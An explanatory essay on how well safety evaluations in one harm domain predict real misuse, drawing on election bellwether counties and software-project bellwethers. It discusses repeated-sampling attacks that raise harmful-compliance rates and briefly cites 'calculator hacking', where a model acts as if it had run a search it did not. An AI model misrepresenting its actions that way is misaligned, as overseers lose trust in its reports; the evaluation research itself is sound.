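# How well safety evaluations on one early domain predict misuse rates across wider deployment

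## What an early evaluation measures and what a misuse rate is

Developers of large language models test each new model for safety before they release it. Testers assemble a set of requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or the text of a fraudulent email, run the model on them, and score how often it refuses. A safety evaluation like this typically uses a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. The developer publishes the scores in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. After release, the public may send the model millions of requests a day, and many people read the early score as a forecast of how the public will use it.

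When a model does well on one set of harmful prompts, its developer may infer that misuse will be low everywhere. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), companies that deploy agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, similarly assume that a good benchmark score means the agent is ready for real use. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat pre-release evaluations as their main empirical evidence. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world.

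An early evaluation may cover only one domain, meaning one kind of harmful use, such as fraud or harassment. It may rely on one early group of users, such as trusted testers, whose habits differ from those of the later public. Or it may be too small to catch anything uncommon. A test can have any of these faults without the others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, covers 100 conversations in each harm category, so it isn't limited to one domain. But three data vendors supplied the conversations, and the user is adversarial in about half of them. Beam refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests and 83.4% of harmful requests with ambiguous intent or a benign framing, or 88.9% overall. The overall rate depends on the mix of the two kinds, which the test's designers chose. Users who sent only ambiguous or benignly framed harmful requests would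 get past Beam's refusals about three times as often as users who sent only clearly harmful ones.

### Four rates

The misuse rate is the number of successful harmful uses of a system per 100,000 requests of all kinds, including harmless ones such as homework questions and recipes. The attempt rate is the number of requests for harmful help per 100,000 of the same requests. The attempt rate depends mostly on the users, although a system that never helps with fraud may eventually receive fewer requests for it.

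The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils. Most published safety scores give the share that it does not fulfil. Anthropic reports "harmless response rates" on harmful requests for its model Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives "safe completion" rates on conversations that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI also runs these tests without the additional safeguards in its products, so the scores reflect the compliance of the model alone, which is probably higher than that of the system people will use.

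The misbehaviour rate is the number of undesired model outputs per 100,000 responses, whether or not the user meant harm. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. Some of these, such as disallowed sexual content, overlap with misuse. Others involve no harmful request, such as "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Misuse can also occur without misbehaviour, since a fraudster may obtain a polite, unremarkable business letter that no grader would flag. Evidence about misbehaviour rates therefore applies to misuse only where the two overlap.

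### From attempts to misuse

For each domain $d$, let $a_d$ be the number of attempts per 100,000 requests and $c_d$ the compliance rate. The misuse rate $R$ is then

$$R = \sum_d a_d \times c_d$$

An evaluation on one set of prompts measures one $c_d$ but no $a_d$, because the testers chose the requests. Every request in the set is an attempt, however often such requests occur in real traffic.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The developer has tested only the domain in the top row.

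| Domain | Attempts per 100,000 requests | Compliance rate | Successful misuses per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested domain | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Fraud | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Harassment | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Total | 310 | | 40.2 |

If the developer applies the tested domain's 2% compliance rate to all 310 attempts, the forecast is 6.2 misuses per 100,000 requests. The true figure is 40.2, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 6.5. The developer knew the exact number of attempts, so the whole error comes from assuming that the other domains have the same compliance rate as the tested one. If the developer had tested only fraud, the forecast would have been 93, too high by a factor of 2.3.

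Testing every domain equally does not solve the problem either. The plain average of the three compliance rates is 12.3%, which gives a forecast of 38.2. This is very close to the true misuse rate, but only by luck. If fraud had 200 attempts and harassment 100, the true rate would be 65.2, but the forecast would still be 38.2 because the balanced test does not depend on the attempts.

Real misuse attempts are spread very unevenly across hazard categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) uses a test of 200 harmful prompts. It has 10 from each of 14 hazard categories, mostly taken from an existing benchmark, and 60 more from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of those 60, 44 fell into hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation, despite a cap on each category. Seven categories, including elections, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, received none. Sixty prompts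 from one source are too few to estimate attempt rates, and the caps distort the proportions further, but they show how much unevenness a balanced test leaves out. An evaluator who knows the mix of cases in later deployment can correct for this by reweighting, which means counting each kind of case in proportion to how often it will occur.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores severity, so it counts an abusive message and a useful step towards a weapon equally. In the invented example, a developer might reasonably worry more about the 0.2 than about the 30, which is a good reason to test severe domains first and hardest. A narrow test can serve that purpose even if it predicts the total misuse rate poorly. Williams and colleagues criticise conventional evaluations as forecasts but still call them crucial for stress-testing and for rare risks.

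The formula also leaves out repeated attempts. It counts requests, but a determined user needs only one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if a model complies with a request once in a hundred tries, a person who tries 392 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model with a reputation for caution. They tried each prompt 50 times, with no clever rewording and with the randomness of the model's answers set high. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the prompts, had reported 31% for a single try, under somewhat different settings. OpenAI includes repetition in one of its tests of Astra, in which an automated attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if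 it withstands all of them. Using that test's result as $c_d$ in the formula would be a mistake, because it is not a single-try compliance rate.

The formula also doesn't record whether the output helped anyone. It counts a fulfilled request as a successful harmful use, which overstates how useful the model is. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran more than 20,000 evaluations of fraud assistance across 14 language models. In 88.5% of cases the response scored low on actionability, and only 5 to 7% of responses looked ready to use or showed specialised insight. Most of the rest were refusals or high-level information that a basic internet search would turn up. A scorer who counted every on-topic answer as compliance would overstate misuse considerably. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring what a person and an AI system can accomplish together, rather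 than the model's output alone. That would be closer to measuring harm, but it requires experiments with people and so costs much more than running a prompt set.

### Level, direction and ranking

Whether an early test is a good predictor depends on what people want it to predict. They may want the misuse rate itself, such as 40 misuses per 100,000 requests. They may want to know only whether misuse will rise or fall when a new model replaces the old one. Or they may want to know which of two models people will misuse less. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls accuracy about the rate "rate calibration" and accuracy about the direction of change "directional accuracy", and treats calibration as the harder standard.

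The direction of change in the misuse rate is easier to predict than its level only when compliance rates in the different domains rise and fall together. Suppose that a new model halves all three compliance rates in the invented example. The test result falls from 2% to 1%, and the misuse rate falls from 40.2 to 20.1. A forecast of the level would still be wrong by a factor of 6.5, but a prediction of improvement would be correct. Now suppose instead that compliance halves in the tested domain but rises from 30% to 33% in fraud. The test shows the same improvement, but the misuse rate rises to 43.1.

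Even the direction of a change in rate can be hard to predict from a conventional test. Williams and colleagues examined prompt sets that OpenAI had assembled from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, comparing the models' scores on these sets predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. In a separate exercise, the researchers ranked models using deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with an unreleased model. With conversations from WildChat, a public set of chats from 2023 and 2024, this method picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time.

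Scoring errors can upset a ranking without any difference between the models. A judge, human or automated, decides whether each response counts as harmful help. If the judge catches a share TPR of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected score for a model with true compliance rate $c$ is

$$\text{TPR} \times c + \text{FPR} \times (1 - c)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each comply half the time. A judge who is right about 80% of the responses from both can still score one at 46% and the other at 60%, because the judge's errors are more often missed harmful responses for the first system and more often false alarms for the second. When compliance is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. In another invented example, the true rate is 2%, and a judge who catches 90% of harmful responses and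 wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would report 6.7%.

### The population is part of the claim

A compliance rate depends on the evaluation as well as the model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a measured success rate is an estimate, and has meaning only once the evaluator has specified what it estimates. The evaluator must define a criterion of success, a distribution of harmful goals from which the prompts come, and the conditions of the attempt. They draw an analogy to medical trials, where nobody would compare two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another.

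An evaluation's prompts can fail to match the population they are said to represent. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" prompts include requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Researchers who reviewed the set judged that complying with only one of the ten prompts under political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A high compliance rate on such a set may be weak evidence of danger. Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because changing the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling changes the rate while the model stays the same.

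Automated driving faced this problem earlier. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that California required of companies testing driverless cars, which list the miles driven and the occasions when the automated system disengaged. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and environments, so a low disengagement rate could reflect good software or easy roads. Crash counts have a different weakness, because a company with more cars on the road will have more crashes to report. Kusano and colleagues improved on raw counts by using 7.14 million miles of Waymo driving as the denominator, but their comparison still depends on geography, road type and operating conditions. Lin and colleagues conclude that the domain of use is "part of the claim itself". For a language model, "2% compliance" is therefore incomplete without the test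 conditions, and adding them makes the claim much narrower, as in "2% on these prompts, with one try each, by this judge's criteria and with the filters off".

Researchers call the wider issue external validity, meaning whether a finding holds for people, tasks and settings other than those studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state the population and context to which its finding applies, and what further evidence would be needed to extend it. This matters for safety because, as *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out, the safety of a response depends on who is using the system and for what purpose. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that, with hate speech, whether an utterance is harmful depends partly on the identities of the speaker and the person addressed.

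Early scores can still be useful as forecasts. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) objects to basing deployment decisions on metrics that lack a stable relationship to their downstream effects, but evaluators can look for such a relationship. It requires that misuse in the tested domain rise and fall with misuse in the others, that the sample resemble real use, and that the mix of users and uses stay steady after the test. The sample must also be large enough to show rare events.

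## Bellwether districts in elections and their record as predictors

A bellwether is a single case that people use to predict the whole because its past results have matched the whole. In American politics, it is usually a county or state that has voted for the winning presidential candidate many times in a row. Election forecasters used one part to predict the whole long before AI developers did, and political scientists have spent half a century checking how well this works. The word comes from shepherding, where the lead sheep wore a bell so the shepherd could tell where the flock was going without seeing it (Gimpel, Reeves and Trende, 2022, *Reconsidering Bellwether Locations in U.S. Presidential Elections*). Researchers in medicine, finance and software have since borrowed the term.

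Maine was the best-known bellwether for decades. It elected its governor and members of Congress earlier than the rest of the country because of its cold weather and autumn harvest. The Newberry Library dates Maine's reputation to at least the 1840s, when the party that won the governorship tended to win the White House too. People said, "As Maine goes, so goes the nation." Republicans did well there in September 1936 and, according to VTDigger (2022), took this as a sign that Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt in November. Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states, losing only Maine and Vermont. His campaign manager then revised the saying to "As goes Maine, so goes Vermont," as the political scientists Grofman and Chen recall in *Bellwether counties are mostly a matter of chance*.

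The magazine *Literary Digest* correctly predicted every presidential election from 1916 to 1932 with its postcard polls, but its 1936 forecast also failed. History Matters recounts that more than two million people returned cards that year, and the magazine forecast from them that Landon would win 57% of the vote. If the respondents had been a random sample of voters, the sampling error would have been under a tenth of a percentage point.

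### Three kinds of bellwether

In 1975 the political scientist Edward Tufte and his student Richard Sun published *Are There Bellwether Electoral Districts?*, which separated three things that people might mean by the word. An all-or-nothing bellwether votes for the winner in every election over some period. A barometric bellwether comes within 2.5 percentage points of the national result each time. A swingometric bellwether matches the national swing, meaning the change in the vote since the previous election. Gimpel and colleagues allow 2.5 points either way for this too. If $v_t$ is one party's share of the county's vote in election $t$, and $n_t$ is its national share, the barometric condition is

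$$|v_t - n_t| \le 2.5$$

and the swingometric condition is

$$|(v_t - v_{t-1}) - (n_t - n_{t-1})| \le 2.5$$

In the terms used earlier for misuse rates, a barometric county would predict the level of the national vote, while a swingometric county would predict only the change in it. Vigo County in Indiana was barometric from 1968 to 1996. Minnehaha County in South Dakota was swingometric over six elections up to 2020, matching the national swing although it was more Republican than the country throughout.

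An all-or-nothing county, one that has voted for the winner every time, need not have a vote share close to the national one. The election analyst David Leip (2001) listed eight counties that had voted for the winner in all ten presidential elections from 1960 to 1996. The country split almost evenly in 2000, but Leip's figures show George W. Bush winning one of the eight, Ferry County in Washington, by almost 32 points, and Al Gore winning another, New Castle County in Delaware, by more than 20.

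Tufte and Sun found 35 counties that had been barometric in all eight elections from 1936 to 1964, then tested them on the 1968 election. That year, 14 of the 35 came within 2.5 points of the national vote again, another 10 came within 5 points, and the remaining 11 missed by more than 5 points.

A success rate of 14 out of 35, or 40%, is much better than an ordinary county's. Gimpel and colleagues count just over 9% of all counties inside the barometric band in 1976, and 2.4% in 2016. They describe the band sometimes as a share of the vote and sometimes as a margin between the candidates. Reading it as a margin would make the band half as wide, but even double their 1976 figure is far below 40%. Still, a forecaster who relied on one of the 35 had almost a one in three chance of being wrong by more than 5 points, and the average winning margin in presidential elections from 2000 to 2020 was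 only 3.5 points.

Tufte and Sun therefore concluded that there are no bellwether districts, "at least not if they are chosen before the fact." They thought people should probably forget the all-or-nothing kind especially, and gave Crook County, Oregon, as an example of a place where sending reporters before an election would be a waste of time. Time's *The Tea Leaves Were Wrong* later listed Crook County and the quality of that year's Bordeaux among the omens of the 1992 election.

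### How looking back creates a record

Suppose that every county chose its candidate by tossing a fair coin. The chance that a given county would pick ten winners in a row is 1 in $2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so about three would do it by luck:

$$\frac{3{,}100}{2^{10}} \approx 3$$

If about 3,000 counties each had an independent 50% chance of matching the winner of an election, about three would match all ten winners in a run of ten elections, and another 30 or so would match nine. A county chosen before the ten elections would almost certainly miss at least one winner. Someone who searched all the results afterwards would have a 95% chance of finding at least one perfect record, but a county with that record would still have only a 50% chance of matching the next winner.

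Grofman and Chen make the same argument for shorter runs. They calculate that if each county's result were a fair coin toss, 28 counties would have seven straight successes and 197 would have six out of seven. They assume about 3,600 counties, which is too many, but the correct number would still give about 25 and 170. Tufte (2008), in *Data mining coincidences*, treats bellwethers as an example of a wider hazard in data mining, where people have an incentive to find patterns and the only protection is to test them on new cases.

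Anyone looking for bellwethers can also choose which election to start counting from. Eight counties picked every winner in Leip's window of 1960 to 1996, and 81 did in Gimpel and colleagues' window of 1964 to 2000, which drops one election and adds another. Vigo County became famous for picking the winner in 30 of 32 elections. HuffPost's *There Are No Bellwether Counties* counted from 1840 instead and found that Vigo had picked the winner in 32 of the 41 elections with data, a record that nine other counties equalled or beat.

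HuffPost also found 90 occasions between 1840 and 2012 on which a county entered an election having picked the previous 15 winners, and the county got the next election wrong in 47% of them. The 90 cases come from only 43 counties, so they are not fully independent, but a sixty-year record was evidently a poor guide to the next result. Ferry County's streak began in 1960, survived a tied vote in 1988, and ended in 2008 when the county voted for John McCain. Tufte called bellwether counties "the B.S. of coincidence" in comments to a local newspaper.

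Bellwether counties can vote for different candidates in the same election. WFIN's *Election results in 7 key swing counties* (2024) listed seven counties that had voted for the winner for decades, with some exceptions. That year, some voted for Donald Trump and others for Kamala Harris.

### Why counties are not coins

The coin model shows how streaks can arise without voters having any special insight, but it predicts the number of bellwethers badly. Between 1920 and 1956, more than 7% of counties, or over 200, picked all ten winners, while coins would give three. Gimpel and colleagues count 25 ten-election bellwethers as of 1980, 81 as of 2000 and one as of 2020. More recently, there have sometimes been fewer bellwethers than chance would produce. MinnPost's *Why do Clay County voters keep picking winning presidential candidates?* (2023) reports that only nine counties had picked every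 winner since 2000. Fair coins would have produced about 48 over those six elections.

Unlike coins, real counties have lasting party loyalties. *Persistence in voting behavior* (2015) compares each county's vote from 1980 to 2012 with the average county's in the same year, and studies "strongholds" that remain on one side of the average. A stronghold is likely to pick the winner when its own party wins and unlikely to when it loses. Counties also differ from coins in that they respond to the same candidates, recessions and wars, so their votes tend to move together. In a landslide, most counties pick the winner.

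Both differences mattered after the 2020 election. Nineteen counties had voted for every winner from 1980 to 2016. Trump won 18 of them but lost the election, and his supporters argued that this was too improbable to have happened without fraud. If the counties had been independent fair coins, the chance that at most one of the 19 would match the winner would have been 20 in 524,288, or about 1 in 26,000.

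Grofman and Chen are right to call the fraud claim "basically absurd", and their argument about polarisation answers it. As more counties become reliably Republican or reliably Democratic, fewer can switch parties with the winner. They also write that bellwether success is almost entirely a matter of random coin tosses. That explains why the 19 streaks existed, but it doesn't answer the fraud claim, because independent coins would not have failed together.

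By 2020 this sorting was so extreme that Joe Biden won the presidency with 17% of counties, the lowest share on record. Trump won the other 83%, and at that rate he would have won at least 18 of 19 randomly chosen counties about one time in seven. The 19 bellwether counties were also similar to each other. Research that Grofman and Chen cite found them whiter, older and less educated than the country as a whole. According to The Spokesman-Review's *For 40 years, this Washington county has picked the winning candidate*, 17 of the 18 that failed were in the Midwest and Northeast. Similar voters in neighbouring regions are likely to shift their votes together, so the 18 failures are much weaker evidence than 18 independent failures would be.

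### Fifty more years of data

Gimpel and colleagues repeated Tufte and Sun's test with county results from every presidential election between 1932 and 2020, about 70,000 county results in all. For each kind of bellwether they asked whether a county that had met the standard in the last $k$ elections was more likely to meet it in the next one. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

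$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = \alpha_t + \beta B_{it}$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the probability that county $i$ meets the standard in election $t$, and $B_{it}$ is 1 if it did so in all $k$ previous elections and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_t$ varies by election because success is easier for every county in some years. A positive $\beta$ means that past success predicts future success. The researchers also adjusted their margins of error because each county appears many times.

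| Kind of bellwether | Past record | Effect on the chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 7 elections in a row | about 5 percentage points higher |
| All-or-nothing | 10 elections in a row | about 3 percentage points higher |
| Barometric | 3 elections in a row | 21 percentage points higher |
| Swingometric | 1, 2 or 3 elections in a row | no detectable effect |

For all-or-nothing counties, a longer record did not predict better. Seven straight successes had a larger effect than ten, and two straight successes lowered the chance of a third. That drop is probably because one party often wins twice and then loses. A county that picked both winners may just be loyal to that party, and would then miss when the other party wins. The effect also varied over time. Gimpel and colleagues ran a separate regression for each of the 23 elections, using a record of seven successes,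 and found a clear positive effect in nine and a clear negative effect in four.

Barometric counties did much better. A county with a record of two matches was more likely to match again in 22 of the 23 elections, and clearly so in 13. The effect was largest in 2020, when a county that had been barometric in 2012 and 2016 had a 0.47 probability of being barometric again, compared with 0.02 for other counties. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.47 estimate is wide (0.24 to 0.71) because there were so few such counties. Only three counties had matched the national vote in three elections running.

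This is informative, but it may depend on the national vote staying stable. Winning margins averaged 10.6 points from 1976 to 1996 and 3.5 points from 2000 to 2020. Gimpel and colleagues suggest that barometric records have become more reliable because the national vote now moves less. A county whose vote barely changes will keep matching the national vote while that is also stable, but it might stop matching after a large national swing. Even a county that closely matches the national vote can pick the wrong winner in a close election.

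A record of matching the national swing over one, two or three elections had an estimated predictive effect close to zero. In the separate regressions, the effect was clearly positive for five elections and clearly negative for five others. Small national swings have also made such matches too common to single out any county as special. In 2020, more than 62% of counties swung within 2.5 points of the nation, compared with a median of 12% between 1932 and 1976.

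Tufte and Sun had been a little more positive, since they thought that some counties' swings tracked the national swing better than others', even in later elections. An analysis from Michigan State University supports a version of this idea. It also treats records of picking winners as coincidences, which it attributes to the arbitrary 50% cutoff. It instead ranks Michigan counties by how far they swing and how closely their swings match the state's. Cass County came first, typically swinging about twice as far as Michigan in the same direction. Kent County, which NBC News had chosen to watch in 2020, tracked the statewide trend poorly, with a correlation below 0.5.

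Choosing a county by how its vote changes makes more sense than choosing it by its streak of backing winners. But the analysis covers only six elections, so each county's rank depends on five swings, and the author did not test the chosen counties on a later election. Gimpel and colleagues' results suggest that the counties may predict less well than hoped, although those results concern agreement with the national vote rather than a state's.

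### Small copies of the nation

Gimpel and colleagues found little sign that bellwether counties are microcosms of the country, although people often explain their success that way. If bellwethers had the same mix of people as the country, their agreement with the national vote would have a cause and might be expected to last. But ten-election bellwethers were on average 95% white, compared with 86% for other counties. They were also less densely populated and, over the last 40 years, had lower incomes and less education. The average county is itself whiter and more rural than the country, because a tiny rural county counts as much in the average as Los Angeles County does. The bellwethers therefore differed from the nation even more than ordinary counties did.

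HuffPost also points out that the Electoral College, which allots votes by state, decides the presidency, so the winner can differ from the winner of the popular vote. In 2000, a county that perfectly matched the national electorate would have voted for Gore. Vigo County voted for Bush, which preserved its record of picking the president but made it less representative of the country.

A close result doesn't prove that a county has many undecided voters. Gimpel and colleagues warn that an evenly divided county may hold two committed groups of about equal size. Its result could then change because one group turned out in greater numbers, without anyone changing their mind. Clay County in Minnesota, one of MinnPost's nine, contains both conservative countryside and the increasingly liberal city of Moorhead.

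Some analysts who still use the word "bellwether" no longer claim that such places resemble the country as a whole. Cook Political Report (2020) named ten bellwether counties before the 2020 election but said it was hard to find a true microcosm in such a polarised country. It chose the ten because it expected them to help decide the election. Such counties may be well worth reporting from, but that is a different purpose from forecasting the national vote.

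### The national contest

The other explanation, which Gimpel and colleagues favour, is that bellwethers depend on how the parties compete nationally. Simple arithmetic supports it. Bill Clinton won 49% of counties in 1996, and Bush won about 79% in 2000 by Leip's count. Those shares add up to 128%, so at least 28% of counties must have voted for both winners. Biden won 17% in 2020, which adds up to only 96% with Bush's 79%, so it was possible that no county voted for both men. That would have happened if counties had kept the same order from most Democratic to most Republican between 2000 and 2020.

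Clallam County in Washington was the only county in the country to vote for every presidential winner from 1980 to 2020. It kept that record in 2020 because it had become more Democratic relative to other counties. Before the 2024 election, the Los Angeles Times (2024) wrote that the streak gave "a certain weight" to opinions in Clallam. The county then voted for Harris, who lost, by 52% to 44%. Peninsula Daily News' *Clallam trending toward more blue* describes the result as part of a continuing trend, which probably helped to end the streak. Barabak (2024) concluded that America had no bellwether counties left, down from nearly 20 at the start of the 2020 campaign.

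The issues that divide the parties can also change. The political scientist David Niven, in the University of Cincinnati's *AP* (2020), says that bellwethers arose when the parties divided more cleanly along economic lines, and that culture and identity mattered more in 2020. A county with a typical mix of incomes might have tracked the nation under the first division and stopped tracking it under the second, even if the same people still lived there. A part can therefore stop matching the whole without changing itself, and a forecaster who studies only the part will not anticipate this.

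### Polling in bellwether places

Pollsters use bellwethers in a more defensible way. David Paleologos, who directs Suffolk University's polling centre, surveys voters in places that he expects to match the statewide result. He chooses these places using previous elections, similar types of election and other data, according to Suffolk University (2018). His polls measure how voters there currently intend to vote, so he doesn't have to assume that a county with a good record will back the winner again. He runs them alongside ordinary statewide polls as a check.

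Suffolk University's *The Bellwether Model* claims 89% predictive accuracy. Another Suffolk University page gives the same figure as of the start of 2015, and WGBH's *David Paleologos* gives 85%. The model's best-known success is the 2008 Democratic primary in New Hampshire. Every other poll had Barack Obama ahead, but David Paleologos's polls in the towns of Kingston and Sandown pointed to Hillary Clinton, who won.

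The 89% figure is hard to judge because the model is proprietary and the figure was published without a list of races or any indication of how close they were. Calling nine winners out of ten would be much more impressive in very close races than in lopsided ones. Suffolk also doesn't say how often the leader of the statewide poll won the same races, which would be the natural comparison. It scores ordinary polls by their average error in percentage points, and a ranking on its website puts Suffolk University first with an average error of 3.7 points. The bellwether polls have no equivalent score because they are meant to predict winners, not margins.

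A bellwether poll has two sources of error. The first is sampling error. Suffolk University's *2024 Other States Polls* (2024) includes a survey of 300 likely voters in Door County, Wisconsin, with a margin of error of 5.65 points. The second is the difference between the county and the state, which the margin of error doesn't include and which interviewing more people in the county would not reduce. Suffolk says that its bellwethers usually change from one election to the next because the electorate shifts. The 89% therefore reflects how well Paleologos chooses places rather than how reliably any single place predicts results.

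### Random samples of voters and precincts

Grofman and Chen suggest that people trust bellwethers partly because they know small samples can work. A poll of about 2,000 voters can predict the choice of 140 million, with a sampling error of about 2 points either way, if the 2,000 are chosen at random and answer honestly. Random selection gives every kind of voter a known chance of inclusion, so the sample will resemble the electorate on average, even in ways the pollster has not thought of.

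The same principle works with places. News organisations that project results on election night have long used random samples of precincts, the small districts in which officials count votes. No precinct in the sample needs a good record, or any resemblance to the state, because the precincts are useful only together. If a party's share varies between precincts with standard deviation $s$, and an analyst draws $m$ of them at random, the standard error of the average is roughly

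$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

ignoring differences in precinct size. Suppose that $s$ is 20 points. One random precinct would be almost useless, but 100 would give a standard error of 2 points.

The analyst can make a more precise estimate by using each precinct's previous result to calculate its swing. Swings usually vary less between precincts than vote shares do. If their standard deviation is 5 points, the average swing in 100 random precincts has a standard error of half a point. Adding this average to the last statewide result gives an estimate of the new one. A swingometric bellwether also relies on swing, but this method doesn't require any precinct to match the state's swing, because precincts that swing too far offset those that swing too little.

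Tufte and Sun preferred other prediction methods to bellwethers partly because the other methods' "underlying inferential logic is more secure". With a random sample of precincts, an analyst can calculate the likely error before any votes come in, but the calculation holds only if the counts come from the precincts in that sample. An analyst who replaces slow precincts with quicker ones no longer has a random sample. If the quick ones are mostly small and rural, the forecast will be biased even if there are many of them.

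## Using one domain to stand for the others

The idea that one domain can serve as a bellwether for others is common in research on AI safety evaluation, though the word "bellwether" seems to be rare. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) describes an implicit assumption that safety training makes a model safe in general, so that a model that refuses to help with bomb-making will also refuse to help manipulate an election. Someone who believes this could test bomb-making alone and treat the result as an early sign of how the model will behave in all other domains.

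Evaluators may also use one domain to stand for the others without meaning to, because a benchmark with a general name can focus heavily on one topic. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five safety benchmarks by meaning and found six main kinds of harm, which the benchmarks covered very unevenly. One concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm, so an overall score from either largely reflects that domain. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes that every benchmark state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does not represent.

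### The bellwether method in software research

Software researchers have developed a procedure for choosing a bellwether. In *Bellwethers*, Krishna and Menzies (2017) wanted to predict facts about software projects, such as which files contain bugs. A company can train a predictor on one project's records and apply it to another project, but this often fails. They cite a study in which the predictor worked for only 4% of 622 pairs of projects. A predictor trained on the Firefox browser worked for Internet Explorer, but one trained on Internet Explorer did not work for Firefox.

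Krishna and Menzies therefore looked for a single project whose records predict the others well. Their method has three steps:

1. Discover: train a predictor on one project and test it on all the others, then repeat this with each project in turn as the training set. If one project gives the best predictions for a majority of the others, it is the bellwether.
2. Transfer: use the bellwether's records to make predictions about new projects.
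3. Monitor: keep checking the predictions. If they become statistically worse than before, go back to the first step and look for a new bellwether.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a file contains a bug, they scored each predictor by combining its TPR and FPR, the same rates of correct detections and false alarms that describe a judge of model responses:

$$G = \frac{2 \times \text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

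A perfect predictor scores 100%. Tossing a coin for each file would catch half the bugs and raise false alarms on half the clean files, for a score of 50%.

| What the researchers predicted | Bellwether's score (%) |
|---|---|
| Hours of work a project will need (scored by a different measure) | 98 to 99 |
| "Code smells", which are signs of poor design | 87 to 92 |
| Bugs | 59 to 75 |
| How long a reported issue will stay open | 36 to 57 |

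Krishna and Menzies conclude that three of the four areas had a useful bellwether. In the fourth, issue lifetime, some projects consistently ranked first as predictors, but even these predicted only about as well as chance.

Some of the high scores rest on very little data. The bellwether for hours of work had records of only 12 past projects, and the one for a type of code smell called "feature envy" had nine examples. The bug results are lower but more convincing, because in one test, on a group of Apache projects, the researchers chose the bellwether using older versions and then tested it on the newest ones. The chosen project, a search library called Lucene, predicted bugs better than a project's own earlier version did in five of eight cases. It scored 57 against 32 for Velocity, but only 56 against 75 for Log4j.

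Most of Tufte and Sun's counties failed this kind of test. The software bellwether, Lucene, may have done better partly because it only has to supply a relationship, such as longer files having more bugs, whereas a bellwether county has to match the national result. Such a relationship can hold in another project that has far more or far fewer bugs overall.

*Methods for Stabilizing Models across Large Samples of Projects* (2019) criticises the bellwether method for being very slow and for assuming that only one bellwether exists among hundreds of projects. Trying every ordered pair of 756 projects would take 570,780 tests. The replacement groups similar projects, finds the best predictor in each group, and compares only those predictors at the next level. It ran 29 times faster than earlier methods on 756 projects when predicting bugs, and 104 times faster on 1,628 projects when predicting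 a project's health. *Investigating the Significance of the Bellwether Effect to Improve Software Effort Prediction* (2021) restricts the bellwether to recent projects that finished before the new ones began.

An AI evaluator could copy the procedure by treating harm domains as the projects. The evaluator would score many models in several domains, learn how scores in each domain relate to scores in the others, keep the domain that best predicts the rest, and test its predictions on new models. This can only work if the domains are related.

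### Compliance in seven domains

Bugaud tested five open-weight models on 20 scenarios in each of seven domains. Each scenario had two versions, one asking the model to identify a harm and the other asking it to help commit that harm. Each model responded to every version three times, which produced 4,200 responses. When asked to help, the models complied with 14.7% of requests involving human trafficking and 85.7% of requests involving the design of surveillance systems. An evaluator who used the trafficking result to predict the surveillance result would have underestimated compliance by a factor of 5.8.

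The range is probably wider than it would be for a random set of harms, because Bugaud chose some domains with dedicated criminal laws and others without. Compliance was 25% or less in the four domains with such laws (trafficking, corruption, environmental crime and elections) and about 70% for science fraud. Bugaud doesn't claim that the laws caused the difference, since models may have seen more training examples about famous crimes or may react to obviously criminal words. Whatever the cause, a test built around flagrant crimes could cover exactly the requests that models refuse most reliably.

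Compliance also varies within a domain. In the labour abuse domain, the models never helped exploit migrants but complied with 84.4% of requests for help monitoring workers. If an evaluator used a labour test to stand for other domains, the result would therefore depend heavily on which scenarios it included.

The models' order varied less across domains than their compliance rates did. Bugaud ranked the five models in each domain and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average over the 21 pairs of domains was 0.68, and all 21 correlations were positive. Bugaud puts the probability of all 21 being positive by chance below one in two million, but that calculation treats the correlations as independent when they all come from seven rankings of the same five models. The pattern is probably real but much less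 certain than that figure implies.

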